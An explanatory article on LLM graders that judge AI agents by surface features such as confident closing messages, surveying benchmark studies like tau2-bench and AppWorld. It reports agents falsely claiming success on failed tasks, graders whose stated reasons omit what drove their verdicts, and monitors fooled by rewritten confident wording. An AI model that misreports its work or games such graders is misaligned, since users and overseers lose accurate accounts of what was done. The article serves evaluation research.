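# Proxy substitution by LLM graders

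## What does it mean for an LLM grader to replace a criterion with a stand-in?

An LLM grader is a large language model that scores a piece of work, or passes or fails it, against a written criterion. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or, when the work is a scientific paper, an LLM reviewer. Such graders now mark student essays, research papers, chatbot answers and the work of other AI systems. Proxy substitution is a grading fault in which the grader bases its verdict on a visible feature of the work and reports it as a verdict on the criterion, even though that feature does not settle whether the work meets the criterion.

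Suppose a shop's customer service runs on an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools. A customer asks the agent for a refund. Later, an LLM grader checks the agent's work against the criterion "the customer's refund was issued". The grader sees only the agent's closing message, "your refund has been processed", and answers "pass". Nobody has checked the billing system. The invoice may still be open there because the agent never called the refund tool, a failure Banerjee describes in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog. Two runs of the same agent, with identical code and prompts, can end with the same message even when only one of them called the tool.

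### How an LLM grader works

An LLM grader receives a prompt and replies with a verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes the prompt as P = (I, Q, R), where I is the instruction, Q is the question or task, and R is the response being judged. The verdict is y = LLM(P). The instruction usually contains the criterion, or a list of criteria called a rubric. The response, or artifact, may be an answer, a paper, or a transcript of an agent's actions. Some set-ups add a known correct reference answer for comparison, and some let the grader search or run code first. The grader's evidence record is everything it can see or look up before it decides.

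*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) prints a typical prompt in full. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator, gives it a question and two responses, and asks which response is better on correctness and clarity. The model must reply in a fixed machine-readable format with two fields, the number of the better response and a brief reason. The model writes the reason after the choice, and nothing in the set-up checks that the reason describes what led to the choice.

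Ye and colleagues' notation also shows why the refund is hard to grade. I, Q and R do not include whether the money was sent. Two runs that end with the same sentence therefore give the grader the same P, and it must return the same verdict for both (or the same probability of a pass, if its output varies between tries), even though only one customer has the money. Whether the criterion is met depends on the state of the invoice, which the artifact does not contain. With a fuller evidence record, such as the whole transcript, the grader could at least find that no refund tool ever ran.

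Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, makes this distinction with the terms "transcript" and "outcome". The transcript is the record of what the agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the final state of the environment, such as whether a reservation exists in the database. In the guide's refund example, a language model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to what its policy lookup returned. Ordinary code checks that the refund record reads "processed". The criteria left to the model are response-observable, meaning that the model has enough evidence to judge them.

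LLM graders already have many uses outside demonstrations. Anthropic describes how Descript, a video-editing company, moved from manual grading to LLM graders that use its product team's criteria and are periodically calibrated by people. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) cites platforms that use models to label posts as "hate speech", hiring tools that return shortlists and scores, and an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts". Developers also use such verdicts as training rewards, as Ye and colleagues note, so a grader's mistakes can affect how the next model behaves as well as how the last one is assessed.

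### Four conditions

Proxy substitution takes place when four conditions hold together:

1. The criterion depends on an outside fact, or on evidence that the grader could have consulted and did not.
2. The grader gives a verdict anyway. It does not abstain, that is, answer "cannot assess".
3. The verdict follows a visible feature of the artifact, the stand-in.
4. The written reasons present the verdict as a judgment on the stated criterion and leave the stand-in's role unmentioned.

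In the refund case, the outside fact is the billing record, and the stand-in is a confident past-tense sentence in the agent's closing message. The grader would complete the pattern by giving a reason such as "the agent successfully issued the refund". The verdict follows the stand-in causally. Changing the message to "I was unable to process your refund" flips the verdict even though the billing record is the same, while cancelling the refund without changing the message has no effect on the verdict.

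A grader that replaces a criterion with a stand-in can still reach the correct verdict. If the refund did go through, "pass" is correct, but the grader would have returned "pass" even if the refund had failed.

The clause about unconsulted evidence covers graders that have access to the evidence but do not use it. A tool-using grader that could open the billing system but relies on the closing message instead meets the condition, as does a grader with no access. In agent work, the substitution typically occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task that the state of the system shows it did not finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success.

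People often say that the grader swaps the criterion "silently", meaning that it does not mention the swap in its verdict or reasons. The word does not imply that the model intends to deceive or is secretly aware of the swap.

A grader's written reasons can leave out what drove its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues attached invented dates to 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label in any of its reasons, in any condition. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found exceptions. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 27B named the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%,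 but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 percentage points. On creative writing, their acknowledgment rates fell to 0% and 5%.

These experiments bear only on the fourth condition. The labels were irrelevant additions, no outside fact was missing, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. *The Silent Judge* also asked the models to explain briefly why the chosen response was better, which gave them little reason to list what had influenced them. Still, when a grader cites content to explain its choice, that is poor evidence that content determined the choice.

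### Errors that look similar

A declared proxy is a stand-in that is stated openly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, discuss a rubric that demands "exactly 20 pages" without fixing the layout, and suggest that the rubric's author could offer a workable proxy. Suppose the author writes "count 10,000 words as 20 pages". The grader then scores something other than page count, but everyone who reads the score knows what it measures and can object to the conversion. This case fails only the fourth condition, but that removes most of the harm.

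Sometimes the criterion itself names a surface feature. One rubric in Aich and colleagues' collection of examples, for the task "provide a recommendation", gives five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons. It doesn't check for relevance or duplication, so a padded answer earns full marks. A better grader would not help, because the grader applied the rubric correctly and the fault is in the rubric.

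Misreading a criterion also differs from proxy substitution, because the grader answers the wrong question throughout. "Harmful", for example, can mean physically, emotionally or reputationally harmful. If the author meant damage to reputation and the grader looks for physical danger, it may still judge the physical danger correctly from the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues study a related error, in which a term has several legitimate readings and the model picks one without saying that there were others. Proxy substitution can happen even when the grader interprets the criterion correctly, as it may interpret "issued" in the refund case.

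Finally, general biases operate whether or not a fact is missing. Ye and colleagues catalogue twelve of them. They illustrate the preference for longer answers with two responses that both falsely claim 3.11 is greater than 3.8, one of which is padded and opens with "As we all know, in mathematics". A grader with this bias prefers the padded response, although arithmetic alone shows that the two are equally wrong. The categories overlap, since a bias towards length or confident wording may well determine which stand-in the grader uses when a fact is missing.

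Their remedies differ, however. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small graders showed no length bias when they worked from a detailed exam rubric. Without the rubric, scores inflated and graders agreed less with each other. The official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's benefit. Someone can write down an exam's official answer in advance, but no rubric contains the current state of a particular customer's invoice.

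### Precedents in human judgment

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named the human version of proxy substitution "attribute substitution" in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture, gives their definition. A person sets out to assess one property of an object, the target attribute, but substitutes a related property that comes to mind more easily, the heuristic attribute. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

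The clearest demonstration is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. It used a short personality sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is orderly, fond of neat systems and a dull writer. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, read that the sketch was based on old personality tests of doubtful validity, then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

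With such weak evidence, a sound estimate should rely heavily on the size of the fields. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the small fields, so resemblance and size correlated at −0.65. Yet the students' likelihood rankings correlated with the resemblance rankings at 0.97. The students were asked about Tom's actual field, a fact that doesn't depend on the sketch, but they judged resemblance instead. Kahneman calls this process silent because, in his account, people understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. When they do notice, they correct the answer or drop it.

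A second precedent comes from management accounting, where Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the problem surrogation. A firm wants something intangible, such as customer loyalty, and adopts a measure of it, such as a survey score. Managers then start to act as though the score were the loyalty. Choi and colleagues derived their predictions from Kahneman and Frederick's framework and tested them in two experiments. Managers surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several. Later, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found less surrogation among managers who had helped select the strategy, and *Surrogation* found that the mere presence of a measure can cause surrogation, even when pay doesn't depend on it.

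The structure carries over well to language models. In each case, the target is hard to assess, a related feature is easy to assess, and the judge reports the feature's value on the target's scale without mentioning the substitution. The Tom W. experiment carries over too, because an experimenter can have one set of graders score the stand-in and another score the criterion, then compare the two rankings.

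The psychological explanation is harder to apply to LLM graders. Kahneman attributes the error to a fast mode of thought that supplies an impression and a slow mode that should check it but usually does so laxly. Language models do not switch between fast and slow modes by themselves as people do, according to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026); their training and the user's settings largely determine how much they reason. Mental effort, which *Surrogation* gives as part of the reason managers surrogate, has no obvious equivalent in language models either. Since graders have no pay that depends on the score, the more useful finding from the accounting literature seems to be that a measure is enough to cause surrogation even when pay isn't tied to it. That finding also comes from managers, though, and whether graders behave the same way is a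 separate empirical question.

A larger difference is in what the judge knows. Kahneman and Frederick open their chapter with a survey of mathematical psychologists, several of whom had written statistics textbooks. They gave poor intuitive answers to questions that most could have answered correctly with a quick calculation. They had the knowledge but did not apply it. A grader that has only the agent's closing message cannot determine the state of the invoice, however long it reasons. It can conclude "cannot assess" or estimate how often such messages are true. The psychologists are more like a grader that has tools but never opens the billing system.

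People who grade the output of language models make similar mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of human evaluation in which evaluators often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and groundedness. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. LLM graders are usually checked against human verdicts, so a grader that agrees with people may still be using the same stand-in they use.

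### One phenomenon under several names

The literature has no single name for all this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) treats it as a question of construct validity, a term from measurement theory for whether an instrument measures what it is meant to, as distinct from whether it gives the same reading twice. *GAUGE* (2026) uses "construct gap" and "satisfaction–success gap" for the share of failed tasks among conversations that a grader or a person rated as satisfactory. Marioriyad and colleagues write of shortcut bias. Aich and colleagues use "ungrounded verification" for a rubric that demands a check without supplying a reference, a source or a procedure.

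The names refer to different things. The gap in *GAUGE* reveals false passes wherever an independent record of success exists, but it doesn't measure the reasons the grader gave. The shortcut studies examine those reasons closely, but they use labels that have no bearing on any missing fact. "Ungrounded verification" is a property of the rubric and applies before any grader has run. One of these measures can therefore be low while another shows a good deal of substitution.

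## Which criteria cannot be settled from the artifact, and how well can a grader do without the missing facts?

Anyone who writes a rubric can check it for the risk of proxy substitution before a grader runs, by asking which fact would settle each criterion and whether the grader will have that fact. A criterion is response-observable if the grader can settle it from its evidence record. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) use the term in *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing rubrics. Their main definition counts the prompt, the response and any context supplied with them as evidence. Their instructions for the models that carry out the audit are stricter and rule out external knowledge and fact-checking.

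The broader definition is more useful because it makes observability depend on both the criterion and the record. For example, if the record holds only the agent's closing message, the criterion "The refund was issued" is not response-observable, but adding the billing entry makes it response-observable.

Some work on rubrics assumes that every criterion can be checked from the prompt and response. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, define a criterion as a function g(P, R), which equals 1 if response R satisfies it under prompt P and 0 otherwise. No such function exists for the refund criterion, since the same prompt and response can occur with or without a refund. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) instead requires its rubric writers to use observable criteria. It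 lists "implicit facts", which no automated judge can verify from the rubric text, among the main ways that rubrics fail, and links this failure to a systematic gap between LLM graders and human experts on criteria with implicit cultural content.

### Six kinds of outside fact

Criteria that are not response-observable differ in the fact they need. The stand-ins below are illustrations, and a grader may use others.

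| Outside fact | Example criterion | What would settle it | Typical stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth about the world | "The dosage is correct" | Current prescribing information | Exact figures in a confident tone |
| State of a system after an action | "The refund was issued" | The billing record | A past-tense claim of success |
| Earlier work | "The finding is new" | The published literature | The phrase "we are the first to" |
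| How the work was made | "The student wrote this unaided" | Drafts, or a recording of the writing session | An uneven, personal style |
| Comparison with other submissions | "This is in the top tenth of entries" | The other entries | Polish |
| Later effects on users | "The advice solved the user's problem" | What happened to the user afterwards | Thoroughness and warmth |

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) treats world facts and system states as two forms of what it calls the closed-world limit. But some world facts, such as a drug's recommended dose, are public and fairly stable, so a grader may have learned them in training, though perhaps from an outdated source. It could not have learned a system state such as a database record that changes from run to run.

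A grader that reads one essay at a time can't tell whether it belongs in the top tenth, or whether another student handed in the same text. The missing facts are easiest to supply for comparisons like these, because whoever runs the grading already has the other essays. Novelty is harder to judge, because a search can turn up an earlier paper that refutes a claim to be first but can't completely confirm the claim.

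Even a long record can leave open how a piece of work was made. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers two AI agents in one organisation. Agent A is allowed to read confidential deal documents, and agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log lists the time of every action and shows that each was permitted. But it doesn't record where B got its information, so it can't settle whether B's message used anything A had read.

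Janssen counts a question as answerable if some procedure could work out the right answer from the record. If the same log could arise with or without a leak, no procedure could determine from it whether there was one. A record that tied B's message to its sources would make the question answerable, if that record was accurate. Janssen argues this from logic, and has also designed an experiment with panels of experts but reports no results.

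A grader can only forecast how a response will later affect users, because those effects haven't happened yet when it runs. Even a grader that can open a billing system can't look up whether advice given a minute ago will have solved the user's problem by next month.

### The limit on a grader that sees only the artifact

Let X be the artifact and Z the outside fact. Let C equal 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. C depends on both X and Z, so C = c(X, Z). A grader that sees only X can at best report

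P(C = 1 | X = x) = Σ_z c(x, z) · P(Z = z | X = x).

This is the share, p, of cases with the same artifact in which the work meets the criterion. For the refund, p is the proportion of such closing messages that follow a real refund. A grader that must answer yes or no does best to pick the likelier answer, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p).

A more intelligent grader may estimate p better, for instance by noticing a detail in the message that often goes with failure. But if p for a message is 0.89, thinking harder about the message can't make it 1. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) cites. Whatever a grader computes from X alone carries no more information about Z than X does.

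One of Kumar and colleagues' cases comes from a collection of answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. A user asked what a second-floor addition to a house costs on average. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Kumar and colleagues showed an LLM grader this answer alone three times, and each time it found nothing wrong. When they added the passages, the grader flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same answer would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost.

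Kumar and colleagues require only that the grader can tell apart any two states of the world that call for different verdicts, so it doesn't need all of Z. Let h(w) be what the grader learns about a world w, and let a(y, w) be whether output y is acceptable in that world. Then h is adequate if h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y. For the refund, a yes or no from the billing system is enough.

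### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent has produced 1,000 transcripts, and someone has looked up the true outcome of each.

| | Confident closing | Other closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Task failed | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

A grader that passes every case with a confident closing and fails the rest is right in 760 + 110 = 870 of 1,000 cases, or 87%. It also passes 90 of the 200 unsuccessful cases, or 45%. The probability of success is 760/850 ≈ 0.89 after a confident closing and 40/150 ≈ 0.27 otherwise.

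If the closing is the only informative part of the transcript and the grader has to answer yes or no, no rule can be right more than 87% of the time. Passing only the confident closings reaches that limit. Passing everything is right 80% of the time, failing everything 20%, and passing only the unconfident closings 13%. A perfectly rational grader would therefore follow the stand-in too.

Some real prompts force this choice. In one from *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using graders, an LLM grader receives the task and the trajectory (the record of the agent's steps). The grader must judge whether the agent completed the task and can answer only TRUE or FALSE.

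The grader's mistake is to report "the refund was issued" as if it had checked. It could have written "the agent says it issued the refund, and such statements are right about 89% of the time". That supports the same pass, but it discloses the proxy and gives the shop an error rate to weigh, which a bare "pass" does not. For example, passing the confident group lets through 90 failures, while failing it rejects 760 successes. If a wrong pass does more than 760/90 ≈ 8.4 times as much harm as a wrong fail, the shop would do better to reject the whole group or check the billing system.

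### Finding out how often the stand-in is right

The grader cannot work out the 0.89 from the transcripts, so somebody has to look up the true outcome for at least a sample of them. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that without any true labels, even an unlimited number of verdicts generally doesn't reveal how accurate a grader is, and adding more graders doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example, the grader passes 85% of transcripts, but a perfect grader would also pass 85% if the agent succeeded 85% of the time.

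Vossler and colleagues also show that evaluators using pass/fail verdicts can still rank several agents correctly if the grader makes errors at the same rates for each agent and doesn't systematically confuse passes with fails. With three or more score levels, evaluators generally can't recover even the ranking without further assumptions.

A grader that relies on a proxy is unlikely to have equal error rates across agents, because agents differ in how they write. A second agent might also succeed 800 times in 1,000 and end 760 of those successes confidently, but end 160 of its 200 failures confidently too. The same grader would pass it 920 times, so it would look better than the first agent even though the two are equally good.

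A standard correction for grader error makes matters worse here. It uses two rates measured on labelled transcripts: the sensitivity s₀, the share of successes that the grader passes, and the specificity t₀, the share of failures that it fails. For the first agent these are 0.95 and 0.55. The corrected success rate is

(pass rate + t₀ − 1) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1).

For the first agent this gives the true value, 0.80. For the second it gives (0.92 + 0.55 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.94, which is 14 points too high. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general error, in the limit of many runs, as

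[θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1),

where θ is the new agent's true success rate and s and t are the grader's sensitivity and specificity on that agent. Here s equals s₀ and t is 0.20, so the error is 0.2 × 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.14.

In Ameur and colleagues' partly simulated benchmark of four agents, this correction was off by up to 0.245 and never recovered the full ranking in 250 repetitions. They also cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels. In that analysis, three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone is the cause.

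Taking a majority vote over several calls to the grader does not always help either. If the calls are independent, voting moves the grader's accuracy on each type of run further from one half, so the grader is wrong even more often on the types it usually gets wrong. These accuracy rates can also shift when developers train an agent against the grader, since the agent may learn to end its runs more confidently.

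### When the model already knows the fact

The limit assumes that the grader can learn about Z only through X, but it may also have learned about Z in training. If an essay names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a current model can mark the error without looking anything up. The grader then reports P(C = 1 | X, K), where K is what it learned in training. For criteria about the world, a more capable model may therefore do better simply because it has learned more facts. It has no such advantage when a criterion depends on this morning's billing record, which was not in its training data.

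Some facts seem to be missing from the artifact but can be worked out from it. For example, whether a calculation is correct depends only on the calculation itself, so that criterion is response-observable, however hard it is to check. Greater intelligence directly helps a grader judge such criteria.

Kumar et al. describe a grader's own knowledge as "partial and unreliable", and one of their experiments suggests that it can do harm. They used questions that each came with a correct and a false answer. The grader flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when it saw the question and the supporting text. They attribute the rise to the model forming its own answer from the question and grading against that. The prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. You et al. see a similar danger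 for original work, where a grader that relies on its own knowledge may penalise a valid approach because it is unfamiliar.

### How graders perform without the fact

Kumar and colleagues' main experiment measures how much the missing evidence matters. They gave three models 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Each model judged every claim twice, with and without the document. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. (The invented grader above, at 87% agreement, has a balanced accuracy of only 0.75.)

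The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price was 10 to 17 times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not close the gap. Kumar and colleagues call this a plateau over a narrow range of models. They are right not to present it as a proven limit, because many of the claims may concern facts that some future model will have learned.

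More processing of the same text did not help either. In another test, on answers with marked errors, the grader had a tool that looked for contradictions within each answer. With the tool, it found 30% of the errors, down from 65%, though it also raised fewer false alarms. The answers were internally consistent but contradicted the source. A small language model matched the errors the grader reported to the marked ones, so these percentages are less reliable than the balanced accuracies.

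Whether access to the source helps a grader depends on where the evidence for an error lies. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues coded 49 categories of error by how much of that evidence was missing from the text. Access to the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 percentage points when all the evidence was in the text, but raised it by 21 points when all of it was outside. Across categories, the rank correlation between the amount of missing evidence and the benefit of access was 0.65, or 0.58 without two sets of translations in which the source made the grader worse. Observability therefore seems to be a matter of degree, at least for errors of this kind.

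A missing fact can also make a grader too strict. When grading sentences from news summaries without the article, one grader flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and a slightly smaller share of the faulty ones. The refund grader passes work it can't verify, while this one rejected it, so neither grader's verdict is much evidence of whether the work meets the criterion.

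Graders can do worse than the limit. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) compared an LLM grader's scores for good-faith responses and deliberately problematic ones. Without the source material, the grader scored the problematic responses higher in two domains, by 0.28 standard deviations for one set of news summaries and 1.69 for peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. With the source, it scored the good-faith reviews higher, but only by 0.26. On another set of news summaries, "conspiracy theory" versions with fabricated information scored 0.78 without the article, while summaries written by people scored 0.12. With the article, the scores were 0.70 and 0.23.

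Missing facts cannot explain a reversed ranking. A grader that accurately reported P(C = 1 | X) would at worst fail to separate good work from bad. Here, anyone who knew the ranking was reversed could improve the scores by inverting them, so the grader must have relied on a feature that was more common in the bad work.

A fuller record does not guarantee a better verdict either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* gave graders the full task specification, which was more than the agents had seen, and asked them to separate real successes from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet's score went from 0.640 to 0.632. The paper concludes that the graders had the information and failed to use it.

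## Do graders of AI agents check what happened or what the agent says happened?

An agent's transcript usually contains both its messages telling the user what it did and a record of its tool calls and their results. A grader that reads both can check the messages against the record, so a false claim need not mislead it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani used two large sets of transcripts to test whether graders do this.

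### How often agents claim a success they did not have

The larger set contains 9,876 transcripts from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Models from eight families produced the transcripts. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. Of these runs, 8,146 passed the check and 1,730 failed.

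Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for phrases used to claim completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases used to admit failure or transfer the customer ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A run with only the first kind counted as a false success, and one with only the second kind as an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A manual check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

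The phrase search does not check the agent's specific claim against the database, so if an agent cancels a booking against the airline's policy and truthfully reports the cancellation, the run fails and counts as a false success. The programs that decide success can also be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a grader that operates the system itself. It had two people re-examine runs that had failed the test scripts of another benchmark, OSWorld-Verified. One found 37 runs that deserved a pass and the other found 35. Neither found any wrong passes.

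False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system (dual control). Advani suggests that this check may suppress false claims, but only as a hypothesis, because there is just one such domain, with 15 false successes. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

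The other benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because its agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field after using email, payment and music apps through programming interfaces. Of 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425 (76%). That rate covers only two of four agent designs, since the other two never write "fail". The models are also as old as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

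### How well graders recognised the false successes

For the tau2-bench test, Advani drew roughly 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures. Five models graded whether the agent had completed the task, giving a "yes" or "no" and a confidence from 0 to 1. The failure score is the confidence for a "no" and 1 minus the confidence for a "yes".

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A grader below 0.5 tends to give the true success the higher failure score.

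| What the grader had or did | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Closing message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist of five things to verify | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| All of the agent's messages removed | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
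| Turn-by-turn review | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Whole transcript and task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

No score reaches 0.65, and the scores as a whole are close to guessing. With samples of this size, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so many differences within the table may be chance. A prompt warning that agents sometimes claim completion without having acted did not raise any grader above 0.65 either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, goes further by instructing its grader to prefer concrete evidence to the agent's claims. Its prompt can also supply the true state of the environment.

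On AppWorld, three graders saw only the list of calls each agent had made and, in some conditions, the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, for GPT-4o with a hint that read-only calls cannot change anything. The test compared 100 false successes with 100 honest failures, so the right answer was "not completed" all 200 times, and a perfect grader that gave this answer with constant confidence would score exactly 0.5. The low AUROC is therefore not evidence that the graders failed to detect false success, although Advani presents it as another such failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative, because they mean it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

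### Does the closing message decide the verdict?

The main evidence that graders use a proxy for the outcome comes from the same comparison on tau2-bench. The transcripts that claimed completion and those that admitted failure had all failed, so a grader that tracked only the outcome should have an AUROC of about 0.5. Instead, AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across all 25 combinations of five graders and five conditions, so the graders consistently ranked the false claims as more complete. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the admitted failure gets the higher failure score in about 82% of random pairs. For GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama, the average failure score was 0.27 to 0.36 lower for transcripts that claimed completion than for those that admitted failure. Advani concludes that graders treat confident closing language as evidence that the task is done.

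Closing language can't be the whole explanation, though. In ten of the 25 combinations, the grader did not see the closing message, and in five of those it saw nothing the agent had said, yet the false successes still looked more complete. Perhaps agents that claim success have often done more of the task than agents that hand the customer to a human. A grader that looked at the tool calls would then favour the agents that claimed success for the work they had done, even though the final state was wrong.

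In a small experiment, Advani tested whether wording alone could change a grader's verdict. He took 50 transcripts in which the agent had failed and said so, and had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages in a confident style without changing the tool calls. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became "Your refund has been processed and approved successfully". GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 such transcripts (24%).

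For AppWorld, where there is no closing message, Advani names the length and complexity of the action sequence as the proxy. The evidence for this is weaker, because nobody tested whether lengthening or shortening a sequence changed the verdict. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37, so a grader that rewarded length alone would have favoured the honest failures.

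### Evidence that was missing and evidence that went unused

The task specification may have helped graders a little. When the closing message was included in both conditions, adding the specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, and made no difference to Llama's. Advani takes a slight fall in Sonnet's score as a sign that graders ignored the specification, but the higher score in that comparison, 0.640, comes from a prompt without the closing message.

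Even so, 0.63 is a poor score for that condition, because the specification listed the expected actions and the grader could compare them with the tool calls. This is good evidence that graders left information unused, although some decisive details were missing if they read the study's standard text version of a transcript, which cuts tool results to 300 characters. On AppWorld much more was missing, because a list of calls doesn't include what the apps returned.

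*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems more cleanly. It tested agents on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites and checked whether each answer was based on something the agent had seen. For example, one agent was asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout and gave a confident summary, although its search had returned only loosely related pages. A grader that first wrote down the text and visual details in the screenshots, then judged from those notes, agreed with people on 89% to 97% of judgments, depending on the length of the run. When the same model judged the same runs directly from the images, agreement was 58% to 72%. One of the direct versions used shrunken images, which may have lost detail, but versions that processed the images in smaller groups did no better. The notes came from the screenshots, so they made the existing evidence easier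 to use without adding any.

What graders check affects reported success rates. Google's Gemini agent appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks, but it had seen the required evidence and made only claims supported by that evidence in only 48.6%. Some of the remaining answers are correct, because Nam and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as unsupported. Three people reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the grader had marked as lacking required evidence, and all three agreed in 25.

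Newer graders do somewhat better on tau2-bench. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 read the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the task. Its AUROC for distinguishing success from failure was 0.73, and one in five of the conversations it accepted had failed. When the same model saw neither the tool calls nor the goal and rated how the conversation felt to the customer, its AUROC was 0.49. The two tests differed in both the question and the evidence, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the evidence alone. The 0.73 also doesn't show how much graders have improved since Advani's test, because the failures in *GAUGE* include agents that admitted failure, which are easier to recognise.

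People made the same mistake as the less informed grader. In *GAUGE*, 57.5% of the conversations that a three-person panel rated as satisfactory had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. One transcript that broke off mid-task, with nothing achieved, received 4.6 out of 7.

### Simple detectors that beat the graders

Advani also trained small statistical models to detect false successes. They count single words and two-word phrases, give more weight to rare ones, and learn from labelled transcripts which ones are associated with false successes. On tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, these detectors reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, detectors that used sequences of calls reached 0.95, but they were distinguishing false successes from honest failures rather than failures from successes.

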